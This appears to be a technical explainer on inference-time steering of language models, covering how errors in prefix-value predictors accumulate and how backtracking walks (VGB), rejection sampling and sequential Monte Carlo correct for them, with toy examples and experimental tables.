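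Rohatgi and colleagues show how extreme the problem can get. Suppose the base model writes 40 random binary digits, and only one secret string has the attribute. A predictor that scores every prefix of up to 20 digits as 0 is never off by more than one in a million, but it doesn't help find the first half of the secret string.

They also propose a partial remedy, which is to add a small constant to all the scores. This prevents any score from being far too low, provided every error is small compared with the chance of success from the prompt. Choosing the constant requires an estimate of that chance, which is hard to get from rollouts when the attribute is very rare.

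### A slight bias towards one letter

If the target is a toy string with no c, the correct steered probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b and 0 for c. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a predictor that is exact except that it overestimates the value of any prefix ending in a by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 10%, the probability of a becomes

1.1 / (1.1 + 1) = 0.524

The divergence at each letter is 0.0011 nats. It adds up as follows:

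| Length | Expected number of a's, correct | Expected number of a's, steered | KL divergence, in nats | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 11.3 | 0.98 |

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It at first grows with the square root of length, because the excess of a's grows in proportion to length while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of length. It then levels off, because it can't exceed 1. At 1,000 letters, someone who counted the a's could tell a steered string from a correctly sampled one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

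These strings all still have the attribute, but the error changes which acceptable strings the program writes. A test that only checks for the attribute would miss this. A slight excess of one letter is harmless, but the same effect could make a chatbot's formal replies all use the same few phrases.

### A score that arrives one token late

In the other example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the predictor has no bias. The base model writes random zeros and ones, and the target distribution multiplies a text's weight by e for every 1 it contains. Correct steering therefore picks 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. The predictor gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one token shorter.

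All candidates for the next token now have the same score, because the score does not yet depend on that token. Steering has no effect, and the program picks 1 half the time. In 1,000 tokens, it writes about 500 ones instead of 731, and the divergence is 120 nats, even though no score is off by more than a factor of two.

A delayed predictor can do well in tests. In the toy model, a delayed score for "contains a c" is perfectly calibrated, and its average drift is zero for every group of prefixes with the same score. A developer can detect the delay by grouping prefixes by their last token instead. In the binary example, the score always rises on the step after a 1 and falls on the step after a 0. Smoothed detector scores have a similar delay, so they may also work poorly for steering.

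### Predictors whose errors do not accumulate

The growth comes from the leftover R factors. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that it disappears if the predictor is temporally consistent, meaning its scores are the exact values for some judge, not necessarily the intended one. Every R is then 1, and a text's probability is P(text) × S(text) / S(prompt). If both scores are within 10% of the truth, that probability is off by at most 21%, however long the text is.

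In the letter example, suppose the predictor still overestimates finished strings ending in *a* by 10%, but each earlier score is the exact expected value of the finished strings' scores. All earlier prefixes of the same length without a *c* then have the same score, so only the last letter is biased. The total divergence is 0.0011 nats at any length.

A predictor trained with the temporal-consistency loss may come closer to this condition but isn't guaranteed to meet it. A developer can guarantee consistency by defining the score as the prefix's probability under a fine-tuned language model divided by its probability under the base model. These scores are consistent because the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities sum to one. But steering the base model with them only reproduces the fine-tuned model, so the developer still has to do the fine-tuning. Rohatgi and colleagues note that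 such implicit value functions seem to guide generation better than explicit ones but may be harder to learn.

A consistent predictor can still be wrong. If its scores for finished texts reflect a bad definition of formality, steering will apply that same definition.

### Errors from outside the predictor

Limiting the candidates to the most likely tokens increases the divergence at every step. If the excluded tokens account for 0.1% of the true conditional probability each time, the increase is about 0.001 nats per token, nearly as much as in the letter example. After 1,000 tokens, the texts the program can produce account for only 37% of the true distribution's probability, and scoring the candidates more accurately can't recover the rest.

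Multiplying separate predictors for several attributes causes an error whenever the attributes depend on each other, even if each predictor is exact. The predictors' own errors also multiply. If two predictors each overestimate the same token by 10%, the token gets 21% too much weight, and the divergence per token is about four times as large as with one such predictor.

Raising the steering strength has a similar effect. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weights whole texts by their scores raised to a power α. If the logarithm of each score is off by at most δ, the logarithm of its weight can be off by as much as αδ. The paper therefore recommends choosing α according to how much one trusts the verifier. In token-by-token steering, α = 3 would turn the 10% overestimate into a 33% overestimate and multiply the divergence per token by about nine.

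Steered prefixes may also differ from those in the training data. A predictor is usually trained on ordinary output from the base model, while the KL sum averages over output from the steered program. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a text is 40 binary digits, and only texts that start with 20 zeros receive any reward. Among those, the text with one secret ending has about a million times the reward of any other, so it makes up half of the true conditional distribution.

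The predictor steers correctly to the 20 zeros but doesn't account for the secret ending. Its average relative error on base-model prefixes is about one in a million, because those prefixes almost never start with 20 zeros. Steered text always starts with them, and the predictor is useless from that point, so steering produces the secret ending only about once in a million attempts.

One way to limit these errors is to train the predictor on steered prefixes as well, with the base model writing the rollouts so that the labels still describe its prefix values. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops a theory for a related case, where a verifier learns while its decisions shape the reasoning it receives next. Its guarantee applies to new problems under that joint process, not to text the generator would have written alone. Every change to the predictor changes the steered prefixes, so a developer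 may need several rounds of sampling and labelling.

### Rejecting whole texts

The simplest remedy is to drop the predictor and sample complete texts until the judge accepts one. This method is exact but slow when the attribute is rare. Generating a toy string without a c takes an average of 7.6 attempts at length 5, about 430,000 at length 32 and 4 × 10¹⁷ at length 100.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares rejecting whole texts with checking each token as the model generates it. Suppose the only acceptable string is D zeros and the model picks 0 or 1 with equal chance. Rejecting whole texts then takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average, while rejecting one token at a time takes 2D if the verifier judges every prefix correctly. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

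Whole-text rejection is still the best choice for common attributes, because it needs no predictor and takes few attempts. If 30% of texts qualify, it takes 3.3 attempts on average.

Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefixes at each step, can fail even when the values are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, each text is 20 binary digits long. Every text starting with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A text starting with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. The average reward is therefore 1/1,024 after an opening 0, half the average after an opening 1. A beam search with up to 512 candidates discards every text starting with 0 by the halfway point, so its final text has a reward of 1/512. Correct steering, which weights texts by their rewards, produces a text with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

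### Erasing and rewriting a few tokens

In Botta and colleagues' method, a verifier estimates after each new token whether an acceptable text can still follow. If the verifier rejects the prefix, the program erases the last B tokens, replaces them with the base model's most likely tokens, and continues sampling. It may do this at most Q times, so it writes at most QB extra tokens.

They tested the idea on the *Dyck grammar*, the set of correctly nested bracket strings, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A small language model learned to write strings of 32 brackets. The researchers then gave it unusual openings, found 441 cases where it made a mistake, and cut the text off just before the mistake. Continuing normally from there succeeded 33.1% of the time. Forcing the program to erase some tokens first gave these results:

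| Tokens erased | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Erasing one token hardly helped, which suggests that the problem began earlier, with a prefix unlike the model's training data. However, the original openings were already 25 to 31 tokens long, so erasing eight tokens must have removed part of the opening too. The 79% therefore partly reflects an easier task, and a user who needs to keep the opening could not expect the same gain.

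The researchers also knew where the mistakes were. When a trained linear verifier decided when to erase, the best setting allowed up to four erasures of six tokens and gave 92.1% correct completions. A more realistic test used 10,000 new openings. With ordinary sampling, the verifier reduced errors from 462 to 200. When the program first excluded the least likely tokens, a standard precaution, there were 240 errors without the verifier and 179 with it, so the precaution alone achieved most of the total reduction in errors.

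In a more practical task, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested test cases were distinct and correct, compared with 66.0% with the best ordinary sampling settings and 66.3% with a verifier that gave random scores. The gain over ordinary sampling is only slightly larger than its standard error over five runs. Deeper verifiers were slightly better at recognizing wrong prefixes (97% against 96%) but did not lead to better test cases.

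This method doesn't sample from the true conditional distribution, even with a perfect verifier, because the verifier checks only whether success is possible. Suppose the target is a random three-digit binary string with at least one 0. Checking token by token allows anything until the prefix is "11", then forces a 0, so "110" has probability 1/4 and the other six valid strings have 1/8 each, although all seven should have 1/7. Botta and colleagues accept this because someone who needs one valid proof or program may not care how often each valid one appears.

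### A random walk that can go back

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, keeps the distribution correct. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted it from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989. At each step, the program either adds a token or deletes the last one, with these weights:

- adding token x: the base model's probability for x, times the score of the longer prefix
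- deleting the last token: the score of the present prefix

With the exact values for the five-letter toy strings, the prefix "ab" has a score of 8/27. Adding "a" has a weight of 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27, adding "b" has the same weight, and adding "c" has a weight of 0. These weights sum to 8/27, which is also the weight of deletion, so the program deletes half the time. Temporal consistency makes this true for any exact predictor, at every prefix between the start and a finished text.

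These deletions correct for the predictor's delay, though they seem wasteful when the predictor is perfect. The delayed score comes too late to help the program choose a token, but it can still help the program decide whether to keep one. In the binary example, the program deletes a 0 it has just written 65% of the time and a 1 only 41% of the time.

The distribution is right because, over a long run, the program moves from a prefix to its one-token extension as often as it moves back. The frequency of these moves is proportional to P(longer prefix) × S(longer prefix). A finished text has only one neighbour, so the time the program spends there is proportional to P(text) × S(text). If the judge scores finished texts, this is exactly the true conditional distribution. Errors in the earlier scores affect how quickly the program reaches this distribution, but not the relative frequencies of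 the finished texts.

If all earlier scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of their true values, the walk needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a text of H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may end at an unfinished text, so the program has to repeat it up to about H times, which brings the total to about H³ steps. A known modification reduces the total to about H². For 1,000 tokens, that is still about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary steering.

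The guarantee is much weaker if the scores are accurate only on average or no exact judge is available. The walk then still produces most correct texts at rates not far below the right ones, but it may not match their exact frequencies.

### How VGB performed

The version of VGB in the experiments stops at the first finished text. This is faster but gives up the exactness guarantee. In the main test, a language model had learned bracket strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, and had to complete an opening of 16 round ones. The predictor learned from 10,000 completions of that same opening. Each method then wrote 3,000 completions without access to the judge:

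| Method | Average steps per completion | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of eight candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Both versions of VGB produced varied strings with high accuracy, while picking the best of eight candidates produced the same few strings repeatedly.

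Rohatgi and colleagues then used the judge at the last token and compared where the opening brackets fell in completions of 12 unusual prefixes. VGB was closer to the correct distribution than token-by-token steering for all 12, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. VGB with momentum, the faster walk, was no better than token-by-token steering by this measure.

VGB took an average of 416 steps in that test, while whole-text rejection, which is exact, would have taken 604. The difference is modest because the base model already succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time. VGB's advantage should be much larger for rarer attributes or longer texts, where rejection becomes impractical, but this experiment didn't test that.

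The results on Python test cases were mixed. With a half-billion-parameter model, VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 70, compared with 92 for token-by-token steering, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and the number of distinct cases.

Backtracking improved ordinary prose in an experiment that used no trained predictor. The model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. Blocking every token that contains an "e" produced "hamburgars" in one text, because the model had already started the word and could no longer spell it correctly. VGB could go back and choose another word. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by blocking, and a larger language model gave them higher probabilities.

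Two later papers extend the method to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in tokens in any order, where going back means masking a token again. The walk still converges quickly when the scores are off by a substantial factor. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data. In its experiments, larger predictor errors slowed the process but left final accuracy about the same. Ordinary guidance and a fixed number of parallel drafts both distorted the results in the same experiments.

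### Steering several drafts at once

*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects errors by comparing drafts that a program writes in parallel. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a trained prefix predictor, which they call a *twist function*, to decide which drafts to continue. At each step, the program:

1. adds one token to each draft, sampled from some distribution q
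2. gives the draft a weight of [P(token) / q(token)] × [S(new prefix) / S(old prefix)]
3. draws a new set of drafts from the old ones, with repetition, in proportion to their weights

At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces S(new prefix). The program then picks one finished draft in proportion to the final weights.

For example, suppose the base model extends four toy drafts to "ab", "ba", "aa" and "bc". With exact values, the three drafts without a c each have a weight of 1.5, and "bc" has a weight of 0. The new set contains four drafts drawn from those three, so at least one appears more than once.

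The ideal twist function is the prefix value, and Zhao and colleagues describe FUDGE's training method as one way to learn it. They also show that the ordinary steered distribution is the best choice of q for a single step. The weight is then Z(old prefix) / S(old prefix), the inverse of the R factor that steering leaves behind. In the example with too many a's, a draft has a weight of 0.955 after an a and 1.05 after a b, so drafts with more a's get fewer copies, which counteracts the bias.

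This correction is exact only in the limit of many drafts. With a limited number, the program can choose only among the drafts it has, and repeated copying can leave most of them with the same opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) therefore redraws only when the *effective sample size* is low. The effective sample size is 1/ΣW², where the W are the weights scaled to sum to one. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.06. To restore variety, the method also tries random changes to the drafts, accepting or rejecting each in a way that preserves the target distribution.

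A score can help even if it isn't learned. McCurdy and colleagues, who steered language models towards chosen grammar, explain that the weights vary less when the score better anticipates the final result, while the target stays the same. Their program can also drop a draft as soon as its score is 0, because they allow a score of 0 only when no continuation can succeed.

### How many drafts are enough

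Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a limit on the error for N drafts of length H when the base model proposes the tokens:

total variation distance ≤ √(H² C (D + 1) / N)

C is the largest factor by which the true conditional distribution raises any next-token probability, and D measures how far the predictor's weighting of prefixes is from the correct one. For toy strings of 32 letters, C is 1.5. Even with a perfect predictor (D = 0), guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 would take about 150,000 drafts. The bound covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how many drafts are needed in practice. It is mainly useful for showing that the predictor only has to be accurate on average over the correct distribution, and that the required number of drafts grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially.

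Drafts can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows in proportion to H, while VGB needs at least about H² sequential steps. But ordinary sequential Monte Carlo can need at least about √H drafts even with perfect scores, whereas simple steering would then need only one. Golowich and colleagues remove this weakness by accepting or rejecting each extended draft until N are accepted. They also prove that when scores are off by a constant factor, no method of this kind without lookahead can work at every length with a fixed number of drafts.

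*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that the number of drafts needed depends heavily on q. Using the base model as q can require a very large number in the worst case, while the best q can require only one if the predictor's violations of temporal consistency are small. But sampling from the best q requires scoring the possible next tokens for each draft, which offsets some of the computation saved by generating fewer drafts.

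### Measuring the error in practice

A developer can measure steering error directly when the attribute is common enough. The base model writes texts, the judge picks out those with the attribute, and the developer calculates how probable each one is under the base model and under steering. Then

KL(P* ‖ Q) = average of log[P(text) / Q(text)] − log P(attribute)

This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the earlier sum, so it is sensitive to accepted texts that steering makes too rare. It is infinite if steering can't produce one of the accepted texts at all.

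For rarer attributes, Zhao and colleagues estimate P(attribute) from the weights in sequential Monte Carlo. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate, whatever scores the program uses, but its logarithm is too low on average. With one exact sample from the target distribution, the method also gives an estimate of the logarithm that is too high on average. If the two logarithm estimates are close, both the attribute's probability and the sampling error are well established.

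A low divergence from the target distribution doesn't necessarily mean better answers. When Golowich and colleagues steered a model from its behaviour under one prompt to its behaviour under another, more accurate predictors gave a closer match to the target distribution, as their theory implies. In mathematics, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 drafts was more accurate than choosing the best of 32 complete answers on most problems, but predictors with larger estimated errors often gave higher accuracy. A likely reason is that the true conditional distribution keeps the model's correct solutions in their original proportions, while someone solving a problem needs only one of them.
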